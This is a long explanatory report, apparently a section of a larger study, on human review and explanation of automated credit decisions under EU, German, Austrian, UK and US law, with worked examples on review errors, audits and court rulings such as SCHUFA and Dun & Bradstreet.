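Some officials see less value in such checks. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, questioned human-in-the-loop checks and suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. Under that approach, the bank and its leaders answer for what the AI does, whatever controls they choose. Britain already has a version of this, in which banks must name senior managers who answer personally to regulators for their part of the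 business.

A supervisor can ask for both, as the CBUAE and MAS do. The disagreement matters when a supervisor has to decide what counts as good evidence. One bank may show that an employee signed every refusal, while another may show that its refusals were rarely wrong, even though nobody read most of them. The EBA's position favours the first bank, and an accountability-first position favours the second.

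#### Volume and speed

Having people check everything is expensive. At one minute per check, five checks on each of 1,000 loan applications a day take 83 hours, or more than ten full-time employees, which a bank might accept. Spending a minute on each of a million card payments a day would take more than 2,000 employees, and a minute is too long for a shop to wait for a payment.

Someone who favours human checks can reply that they need not cover every application. A bank could have people review the applications near its threshold, where a small correction changes the result, and a random sample of clear refusals. The sample is needed because reviewing only applications near the threshold tends to miss the largest errors. With the threshold at 10%, the applicant with an estimated risk of 12% would get a reviewer. But an applicant whose monthly income the software recorded as annual income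 might come out at 40%, and nobody would look at that application unless it was in the sample.

Card payments happen too fast for a person to approve each one first, but a loan can usually wait a day. Merkeviciute gave credit assessments as an example of results that people should check, while Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in fraud detection. Merkeviciute did mention false positives in fraud detection as a worry, and a customer whose payment is blocked needs it released quickly. An accountable bank could measure how often it blocks legitimate payments and how long it takes to release them, which seems a better test than whether an employee nominally watched the system.

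AI agents intensify the dispute over human checks because one agent may carry out a dozen steps in a few seconds. Checks at many points are hard to reconcile with the view of Hong Kong's Julia Leung that people cannot realistically review every step. MAS has postponed the matter until 2027, when it will consult on further guidance for agents.

#### What a reviewer can judge

Merkeviciute argued that more complex models need more human controls, so that banks can explain the outcomes. A critic could argue the opposite, because employees are less able to tell whether a model's estimate is right as the model becomes more complex. Both arguments have some merit because they concern different errors. An employee can see that a payslip is out of date, but not that the model overestimates the risk of everyone who has taken parental leave.

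A reviewer can also make a good system worse. Let $e$ be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones that she corrects, and $b$ the share of right ones that she mistakenly overturns. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

$$ec > (1-e)b.$$

Suppose an employee reviewing a model's recommendations corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 3% of the right ones. If the model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, she corrects 8 and wrongly overturns about 2, so her review is well worth having. If the model improves and is wrong in only 5, she corrects 2 and wrongly overturns nearly 3, so her review becomes slightly harmful even though her skill hasn't changed.

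Defenders of human review can reasonably answer that a bank could lower $b$ by allowing an override only when the reviewer can point to a document or a verifiable fact, and record it, much as the Singapore draft expected. If she then overturns 1% of correct recommendations instead of 3%, her review is worthwhile again even at an error rate of 5%. But she can no longer act on a hunch, and some soft information is hard to document. The European Commission's experiment with bank and hiring professionals offers some evidence on how large $c$ and $b$ are among real bank staff.

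Counting errors also treats them all as equal. A wrongful refusal may harm an applicant far more than one extra default harms the bank, so a review could be worthwhile even if it adds a few mistaken approvals.

#### Who answers for harm

The accountability argument is strongest on blame. An employee who has to sign 200 files in a day is a convenient person to blame, although she chose neither the model nor the workload. If the board is responsible, the people who set her caseload have to answer for the result. The supervisors agree on this much. The CBUAE and MAS both hold boards and senior management responsible, and Merkeviciute wants bankers always to be able to explain to customers and regulators how an outcome came about.

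A bank can be accountable to its supervisor without being accountable to its customers, though. A regulator may fine the bank two years after it refused an applicant a card, which does not get her the card. A reviewer who can change the decision the following week helps her more, even if that reviewer makes mistakes.

Accountability also works only for harm that somebody can see. When a bank approves too many bad loans, the losses appear in its accounts and its senior managers have to explain them, but wrongful refusals don't appear there. A manager who fears being blamed for defaults has good reason to lower the threshold from 10% to 8%, which would make the bank's results look safer while it turned away more creditworthy people. Supervisors who put accountability first would need to make the bank produce evidence on refusals, for example by lending to some applicants who narrowly missed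 approval or by having staff re-examine a random sample of refusals, which is itself a human check.

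## European Union law: the SCHUFA judgment and the right to human intervention

Bank supervisors in Hong Kong, the Emirates and Singapore mostly tell banks what they should do, while EU law also gives customers enforceable rights. Three laws matter most to someone refused credit: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only if software in effect decided alone, but the other two laws also cover decisions in which an employee took part.

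### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It is less clear whether a blocked card payment qualifies. A block that an employee lifts after ten minutes probably does not, but one that keeps a customer from her salary for a week probably does.

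In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the "right not to be subject to" such decisions is a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, although the wording resembles an opt-out. The woman whose credit card application the bank refused would therefore not have had to object to automation in advance. This remains the rule in the EU, but the United Kingdom has since moved away from it.

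The ban has three exceptions. A bank may let software decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. As the Romanian news site Financiarul points out, the contract exception requires the automated decision itself to be necessary, so it isn't enough that the customer applied for credit.

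A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. The refused card applicant could use these rights to point out that she is back on full pay. If the bank relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these safeguards include the same rights.

The bank must also tell customers that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that this information must be an explanation the customer can understand.

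### Why the score can be the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing her with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

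OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA in 2020. She then sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU answered yes in December 2023. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet their payments. Nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. On the score's effect on OQ, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied heavily on this finding. The CJEU did not itself investigate how banks use scores, and it did not rule that every SCHUFA score is a decision.

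The Court read Article 22 broadly mainly because a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation, and Article 22 would not apply to the score even where it determined the outcome. The borrower would also struggle to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to disclose the information it held, and the lender generally would not have it.

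A score that lenders draw on strongly is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis, paragraph 31 of Germany's data protection act. It seriously doubted that this was enough, because the paragraph regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one. The CJEU left that question to the German court. According to *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review of the case law on the German legal blog PayTechLaw, legislators have been working on a new paragraph 37a to authorise scoring explicitly.

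### Two clerks

A lender might receive 100 applications, 20 of them with a SCHUFA score below its usual minimum. The clerk follows the score in every case but one, where she approves a low-scoring applicant who sends proof of a new job. She refuses the other 19 low-scoring applicants, which is close to the "almost all cases" on which the CJEU relied. A court would probably find that she draws strongly on the score, which would make SCHUFA's score itself a solely automated decision.

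The bank's own refusal is a separate decision, and under the EU guidelines it is solely automated if the clerk has no actual influence on the result. But if she reads each file and has the authority to approve it, as her one departure suggests, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. The borrower would then have no Article 22 rights against the bank, only against SCHUFA, which can correct the score but cannot grant a loan.

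The 99% figure proves little on its own, because a careful clerk would also agree with a very accurate score nearly every time. A bank could learn more by giving its clerks old files with only the scores altered and seeing how often their decisions change. If a lower score nearly always turns an approval into a refusal, the score determines the outcome, however long the clerk spends reading the file.

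Suppose another clerk weighs the score alongside income, savings and job history. She approves 8 of the 20 low-scoring applicants and refuses 5 of the other 80. A low score leads to refusal in only 60% of cases, so Article 22 probably applies neither to SCHUFA's score nor to the bank's refusal. It would apply if the bank's software rejected the 20 low-scoring applicants before she saw their files, even if she reviewed the other 80 carefully. PayTechLaw calls this using the score as a "knock-out criterion".

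### What a borrower has to prove

A borrower seldom knows whether her credit score was decisive in the lender's decision, and German courts disagree about how much she must prove. PayTechLaw describes three lower courts that ruled against SCHUFA. The Leipzig court held that an abstract risk that the score was decisive was enough. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive because of SCHUFA's central role in the credit market, and awarded the claimant 3,000 euros for several violations after SCHUFA failed to rebut the presumption. The Bamberg court awarded 1,000 euros. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal all three rulings.

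The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have been stricter, requiring specific evidence that the score determined the refusal in question. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), the Nuremberg court held that a score is not a decision merely because it might have influenced the outcome.

Austria's supreme administrative court agrees. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The company could automatically deny customers payment by invoice or instalments if their score was too low. A lower court had upheld an order requiring the credit agency to explain its scoring to him, without establishing that the company had denied him anything. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the right to an explanation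 requires an actual decision.

This is a sensible reading of the words "subject to a decision", but it means a borrower has to show that the score decided her case before she can demand the explanation that might show it. Borrowers who can show this may learn a good deal. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 the Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to explain the factors and weights behind an unsuccessful loan applicant's score of 85.96%.

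### KSV1870: an unlawful score and a lawful refusal

In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, applied the SCHUFA judgment to the Austrian credit agency KSV1870. In October 2023 an agent had applied to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on a man's behalf. The supplier sent a welcome e-mail and, within a minute, a refusal on credit grounds. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) concluded that no person could have checked the application, looked up the score, decided and written the message in that time. A bank could automate card applications in the same way.

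The supplier appeared to reject everyone whose KSV1870 risk score was 400 or higher. The man's score was 403, which according to PPC Land meant a 3.53% risk of default within a year. After he objected, KSV1870 rechecked his score manually and lowered it to 337, or a risk of 1.98%. He would have passed with that score, though one case can't show how often such a recheck changes a score.

The authority found that KSV1870 had violated Article 22 by calculating the score and passing it on. KSV1870 had no contract with the man, he had not consented, and no law authorised the practice. The supplier's refusal also fell under Article 22, but the authority accepted it as necessary for the contract. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. Even at 6,000, half an hour of human checking for each would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees, which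 the authority considered an unreasonable expense.

This calculation assumes that people would have to check every application, but the customers who need protection are the ones the software rejects. If one applicant in ten failed the cut-off, checking only those applications would take 300 hours a month, which is the work of fewer than two employees. Some German lenders already send unclear cases to an analyst, which also weakens the argument that full automation is necessary, at least for someone who misses the cut-off by three points. But if other authorities follow the Austrian reasoning, a bank with many small applications could use its volume to justify automatic refusals.

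The authority also held that the supplier had respected the man's right to human intervention. He had objected that he could use this right only after the refusal. The authority replied that the right is meant to work this way, since nobody would ask for a review of a decision in their favour. In January 2024, 12 weeks after the refusal, the supplier offered him a different, more expensive tariff. By then he had signed a less favourable contract with a competitor. A review can therefore satisfy Article 22 even if it comes too late to help the customer.

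Both companies had also failed to tell him about the automated decision, and the authority gave them four weeks to explain it. The ban on KSV1870 covers only the use of this man's data, without his consent, for scores that feed automated decisions. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, noted that the authority's decision was not final and expected the companies to appeal. Within a week of that decision, Hamburg's authority had fined a finance company over unexplained card refusals, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

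The outcome is odd because the supplier could lawfully automate a decision that depended on an unlawful score. PayTechLaw reports that most German legal scholars would accept this, because they think an unlawful score does not automatically make a lender's use of it unlawful, though this changes if the lender knows about the problem.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

For consumer loans, the borrower's rights now depend much less on how the clerk used the credit score. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The processing need not be the sole basis for the decision, and the software need not be AI. If the clerk weighs the score among other evidence, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but the borrower can still rely on the directive.

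The directive lets an applicant request human intervention. As part of this, the lender must clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also state her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her without delay that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision. This notice may also give her the evidence of automation that courts demand under the GDPR.

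Unlike Hong Kong's fallback, the directive gives the applicant a review by a person. But Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not specify how independent or senior the reviewer must be, so the clerk who refused the loan could perhaps also review the refusal.

The borrower also has no right to the loan. According to the directive's preamble, a review need not lead to credit, and a lender may refuse someone it considers creditworthy. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much. They should help most where the lender has made a mistake that the borrower can document, as with the card applicant's payslip, and will help less where the model has correctly applied a strict threshold.

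Article 18 also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information on income and expenses, and bars them from using social networks as a source or basing the assessment exclusively on credit history. A bank that approved loans on a credit bureau's score alone would therefore have trouble complying. It is less clear that the article bars a bank from rejecting people on the score alone, because the duty to make a thorough assessment applies before a lender concludes a credit agreement. PayTechLaw notes that neither the article nor its German version specifies how much weight the other factors must carry.

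The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above 100,000 euros. It covers only credit, so it would not have helped the Austrian energy customer, and it does not help someone whose payment a fraud model blocks.

A directive also works through national law. The European Union gave member states until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary rules and until 20 November 2026 to apply them. Germany's new rules apply from the later date. A borrower in a country that has missed the deadline is worse off, because she generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private bank.

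### The AI Act

The AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The Polish news site Dziennik.pl explains that this can include a credit bureau's score as well as a bank's own model, for both consumer loans and mortgages. The category excludes chatbots that only explain the terms on an application form. It also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, even though wrongly blocking an account can harm a customer as much as refusing a loan.

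Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the "deployer", here the bank using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and tell applicants that it uses the system.

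Neither article requires an employee to approve each refusal, so a bank could probably comply with a human on the loop. They also give the borrower no right to a review. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision seriously affects her and she believes that it harms her rights. Dziennik.pl suggests that a bank that mentions only "internal criteria" may not have explained enough.

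Most of this does not apply yet. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the high-risk rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These sections contain Articles 14 and 26.

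Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a borrower could argue that her right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. A bank could reply that the article covers only high-risk systems, and that the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The bank's argument seems slightly stronger, and a borrower would do better to rely on the directive for now.

Some banks may also argue that their scoring is not AI. *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026) describes a continuing debate about the legal definition of AI. A bank that adds up points for income, age of account and missed payments might fall outside the AI Act, but it would still be processing personal data automatically, so the GDPR and the directive could apply.

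### What a borrower can ask for in December 2026

If a bank refused the credit card applicant on 1 December 2026, in a country that has adopted the directive, her rights would depend on how the bank made the decision.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply now? | Yes | Yes, through national law | Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027; Article 86 is disputable |
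| How automated must the decision be? | Solely automated, which can include a score that the lender follows | Any automated processing in the assessment | Based on the output of a high-risk AI system |
| What can she ask for? | Human intervention, a chance to state her view and contest the decision, and an explanation | An explanation, a chance to state her view, and a human review | An explanation |
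| Does it cover mortgages? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it cover blocked payments? | Only if software decided alone and the effect is serious | No | No, because fraud detection is exempt |

An applicant refused a consumer loan by software alone can use both the GDPR and the directive, but if an employee seriously weighed her file, only the directive gives her a review. Financiarul reports that Valentin Ionescu, who heads Romania's Institute of Financial Studies, wants banks and insurers to explain decisions even when AI only flagged a risk to an employee. The directive already requires this for consumer loans, but it gives insurance applicants no equivalent right.

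A token human step falls between these cases. Suppose an employee opens each refusal that the software recommends, spends 20 seconds on it and signs. Legally, the bank should not avoid Article 22 this way, because she has no actual influence on the result. In practice it might, because the file contains her signature and the borrower cannot see how long she took. If the recommendation came from a credit bureau's score, the token step helps the bank less under the SCHUFA judgment, because the bureau's score still counts as a decision when the employee nearly always follows it.

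The token human step does not avoid the directive, because the assessment still involves automated processing. It also would not avoid Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output. From December 2027, it could count against the bank, because an employee who cannot realistically disagree with the system is not overseeing it.

Token human involvement could do the most harm with mortgages, which the directive excludes. If an employee signs the refusal of a 300,000-euro mortgage without reading the file, the borrower has a right to human intervention only if she can show that the signature was a formality. Otherwise, none of the three laws entitles her to a review, and she can get at most an explanation under the AI Act.

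## Two German fines over automated credit card refusals

The right to contest a refusal is of little use to a customer who doesn't know the reason for it. Two German data protection authorities have fined companies that used software to refuse credit card applications automatically and then failed to explain the refusals. Berlin's authority imposed a fine of 300,000 euros in 2023, and Hamburg's imposed one of 492,000 euros in 2025. Neither authority named the company.

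### Berlin: a good score, a high income and no reason

Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) announced the first fine on 31 May 2023 in a press release, *Computer sagt Nein* ("Computer says no"). Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, gives the fullest account. A man applied to a bank for a credit card, and the bank's automated system collected his personal details, income and occupation. The algorithm combined his answers with information from external sources and rejected his application without giving any particular reason. He had a good SCHUFA score and a regular high income, so he questioned the refusal. The bank answered with general remarks about its scoring procedure and would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk.

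BlnBDI concluded that the applicant could not tell which data or criteria had led to the refusal, and so could not meaningfully contest it. If one of the external sources had confused him with a namesake who had defaulted on a loan, he could perhaps have proved the mistake within a day, but he had no reason to look for it. He could only tell the bank that he earned a good income, which it already knew.

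The bank had violated the GDPR's general duty of transparency and the customer's right of access to information about automated decisions. BlnBDI also cited Article 22(3), apparently because the customer could not use his right to contest the decision without an explanation. It read that paragraph together with the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, so it seems to have accepted that the bank could let software decide on card applications. But a bank that does this must tell a refused customer the decisive reasons, which in BlnBDI's view include the data it used, the factors that counted and the criteria for refusing that customer.

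When setting the fine, BlnBDI considered the bank's high turnover and found that the bank had deliberately designed its application and information process this way. It lowered the fine because the bank admitted the violation, had already changed some of its processes and promised further improvements. The bank accepted and paid the fine, according to dpa's *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024).

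### Hamburg: several customers and a larger fine

The Hamburg case looks much the same but involved several customers. Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) described it in *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, a review of the year's fines published on 30 September 2025. A financial company had used software, with no human involvement, to refuse card applications from people with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not adequately meet its legal duties to inform them.

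HmbBfDI reduced the fine considerably, by an amount it did not announce, because the company had cooperated fully and worked hard to improve how it handles customers' rights in automated decisions. The company accepted the fine.

Such reductions give a company good reason to repair its process once an authority is investigating, but less reason to do so earlier, when vague answers still save staff time. Neither fine was large by the standards of the GDPR, which allows up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violations of customers' rights. But HmbBfDI's fine was substantial for that authority, making up almost two-thirds of the roughly 775,000 euros in fines it had imposed that year by the end of September.

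### What the authorities punished

Both authorities punished a failure to explain decisions, and a company can explain its decisions while still letting software make all of them. HmbBfDI noted that the GDPR permits solely automated decisions only under narrow conditions, but it did not announce that the company had failed to meet them. HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, lists the case as a fine for insufficient transparency. Its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that a company whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way people can understand.

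The authorities did not punish the refusals either, even though HmbBfDI described the applicants as having good credit. Data protection law gives a creditworthy applicant no right to a card, and neither authority reported that any of the applicants eventually received one. The fines went to the state, so the customers could hope for an explanation that would give them a chance to contest the refusal.

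The improvements that HmbBfDI credited also concerned customers' rights, not the scoring model. Later applicants may therefore get better explanations of the same refusals.

### What an explanation has to contain

Between the two fines, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more than it already had, and lost in October 2019.

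The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since. CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna asked the CJEU what she was entitled to.

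An expert appointed by the Vienna court had said that the agency should disclose the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 25 to 30, for example). The expert said the agency should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the disclosed information was true.

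The CJEU held that the company must give a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand from it which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must meet the standard even if its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

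Suppose the bank tells the card applicant whom the model put at a 12% risk of default that it considers income, occupation and information from credit bureaus. She can do nothing with this explanation, which is roughly what the Berlin customer got. The full model would be no more useful to her, because it consists of several hundred decision trees. But if the bank writes that it recorded her yearly income as 24,000 euros and would have approved the card at 29,000, she knows to send a payslip, because she is back on full pay and earns 31,000.

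The CJEU's test concerns what was "actually applied", so a refusal letter that gives a clear and plausible but wrong reason would fail it. In CK's case, the Court held that the agency had to explain how the assessment behind the refusal differed from the good score it had sent her.

Often several different changes to an applicant's data would each have reversed the refusal, and the bank chooses which one to mention in its explanation. If the letter mentions only her income, she may never notice that the bank also has a wrong address history for her. The CJEU pointed out that customers can check their data under the general right of access, so she would do well to request a copy along with the explanation. Even with both, she won't be able to see an error that the model makes about a whole group of borrowers.

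#### Trade secrets and delay

Companies can no longer refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrecy. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

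This is a reasonable compromise, since an independent body can check the company's explanation without making the formula public, but the process is slow. CK won a final ruling in October 2019, but the CJEU didn't answer the Vienna court's questions until February 2025, and the case then went back to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a phone contract or a credit card, so most customers depend on the company explaining itself properly the first time.

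#### Why a customer cannot contest without one

The CJEU held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of the information is to let the person state her view and contest the decision. Those rights do not fully protect her if she cannot understand the reasons first. BlnBDI had reasoned in much the same way almost two years earlier.

A customer who requests human intervention without knowing the reason for the refusal has to rely on the employee to find the mistake. The employee can find it if it is visible in the file, but not if the file is consistent and merely out of date. If the customer says only that they disagree, the employee has the same information the model used and little reason to reach a different result. A customer who knows that income was decisive can supply the document that would change the result.

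Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000* (2025) uses the Hamburg fine to illustrate the CJEU's rulings in practice. The law firm notes that the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. The GDPR's standard should therefore remain the main one for refusals made by software alone, although the firm thinks the AI Act goes further in requiring companies to explain the AI system's role in the decision.

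### Who asks for a review: an illustration

Even a well-explained refusal is reviewed only if the customer asks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 applicants in a year, and 500 of these refusals are wrong because the applicants met the bank's own criteria. Suppose also that reviewers correct 40% of the wrong refusals they see.

If 4% of refused customers ask for a review, and the wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than anyone else, the reviewers see 400 files. Twenty of those refusals are wrong, and the reviewers correct 8. The bank could expect to correct the same number by reviewing 400 refusals chosen at random.

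Customers sometimes know that something is wrong, as the Berlin applicant did. If 12% of the wrongly refused ask for a review, the reviewers see 60 wrong refusals and correct 24. But the wrongly refused could be less likely to ask than others, for instance if many have little experience with banks and assume the computer must be right. If only 1% of them ask, the reviewers see 5 wrong refusals and correct 2.

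| How the bank picks 400 files | Wrong refusals among them | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with everyone equally likely to ask | 20 | 8 | 492 |
| At random | 20 | 8 | 492 |
| On request, with 12% of the wrongly refused asking | 60 | 24 | 476 |
| On request, with 1% of the wrongly refused asking | 5 | 2 | 498 |

More generally, let $W$ be the number of wrong refusals, $a$ the share of wrongly refused customers who ask for a review, and $c$ the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct when they see them. A review channel corrects $Wac$ refusals. A random audit of $n$ of the $N$ refusal files corrects $Wc\,n/N$ on average. If reviewers are equally good at both, the channel corrects more than the audit exactly when $a > n/N$. If the audit covers as many files as there are requests, the channel corrects more only when wrongly refused customers are more likely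 to ask than refused customers in general.

A good explanation can raise both $a$ and $c$. A customer who learns that the bank has her old income is more likely to object, and a reviewer can confirm the error more easily from her payslip. If 12% of the wrongly refused ask and reviewers correct 70% of their cases instead of 40%, corrections rise from 24 to 42. Poor customer service has the opposite effect. MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog received 'exploding number of complaints,' 2025 report says* (2026) reports HmbBfDI's warning that many companies use AI to cut customer service rather than improve it. A customer who writes to ask for a review and gets a chatbot's general answer may well give up.

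Self-selection also affects whether a review does more good than harm. Suppose reviewers mistakenly overturn 3% of correct refusals, the rate used earlier for an employee who checks a model's recommendations. In the random sample, they would fix 8 wrong refusals but overturn about 11 of the 380 correct ones. In the set of requests with 60 wrong refusals, they would fix 24 and overturn about 10 of the 340 correct ones. The bank can reasonably give reviewers more freedom when a customer has brought new evidence, and limit them to correcting documented errors in an audit.

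#### What an audit can do that a request cannot

So far a review channel looks at least as good as an audit, provided the right people use it. The audit's advantage lies mostly in what the bank does with the errors it finds. Suppose 6 of the 8 errors in the random sample occurred because the software treats parental leave as a permanent loss of income. Since the sample covers one refusal in 25, reviewers would probably find about 150 such errors if they read all 10,000 files. The bank can instead correct how the software handles parental leave and run all the refused applications through it again. That could also catch cases the reviewers would have missed, and it prevents the same error next year.

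With only six cases, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55 to 325. But even the low end is more than twice the 24 refusals corrected through the review channel when 12% of wrongly refused applicants asked for a review. The audit helps this much only if the errors share a cause that someone can identify and fix. If the 8 errors all have different causes, the bank corrects those 8 refusals but learns little from them.

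A bank should also look for common causes in its customers' requests for review, but it can't treat those requests as typical. In the example where 12% of wrongly refused customers ask for a review, reviewers find an error in 6% of the requested files, compared with 2% of a random sample. In the example where 1% ask, reviewers find an error in 0.5% of the requested files. A bank that judged its software by these requests would put the error rate at three times its true level in the first example and a quarter of it in the second. It would also miss any error whose victims rarely complain.

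Even an audit cannot find applicants who failed the bank's criteria but would have repaid. It also gives the customer no say, and she may have to wait until auditors happen to pick her file.

One man's complaint in Berlin led the bank to change processes that also affected other customers. But the change required an authority with the power to investigate and impose fines, and the man first had to suspect that something was wrong.

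### What complaint figures leave out

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would require data on how many refused customers ask for a review and how many decisions change. The authorities' general complaint statistics are no substitute, because they cover every data protection topic and most people who ask a bank to reconsider presumably never contact an authority. The Berlin authority counted 5,537 complaints and requests for advice from people affected in 2023 (BlnBDI, *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023*, 2024). MLex reports that submissions to Hamburg's authority rose by 60% in 2025, with complaints about social media nearly tripling.

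The two fines do not fill the gap. BlnBDI described one complainant and HmbBfDI "several" customers, but neither stated how many applicants the company had refused, how many had objected or how many had succeeded. These few complaints could be consistent with a few wrongful refusals or with thousands.

A bank could count the requests and changed decisions itself, but it would still lack the most important number, which is how many refusals were wrong. In the example with 24 corrections, it would see 400 requests and a changed decision in 6% of them. This might mean that the software is good, that reviewers are reluctant to overturn refusals, or that the customers who were wrongly refused are not the ones asking. To find out, the bank would also have to check a random sample of the 9,600 refused customers who never asked.

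## Review on request in the United Kingdom, reasons for refusal in the United States

A customer who is refused credit needs to know why, and needs someone who can change the decision. UK law now lets banks fully automate most decisions if customers can get a person to review them. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision, but gives applicants no general right to human review.

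### From a ban to a permission

Britain kept the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU. Article 22 generally banned solely automated decisions with serious effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, a change that Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

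According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a British bank may now base such decisions on its own "legitimate interests". A bank in the EU needs a contract, a law or the customer's consent. The British bank must weigh its interests against the customer's, but it doesn't have to show that a contract makes automation necessary. So a British company would not need to point to the cost of manual checks, as the Austrian energy supplier did in the KSV1870 case.

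Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. A bank may leave a decision that uses such data entirely to software only if the customer has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or if a contract or a law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest. A bank issuing credit cards would struggle to show such an interest, so it would normally need consent. This could matter for models that read account transactions, because payments to a clinic or a church may reveal sensitive facts.

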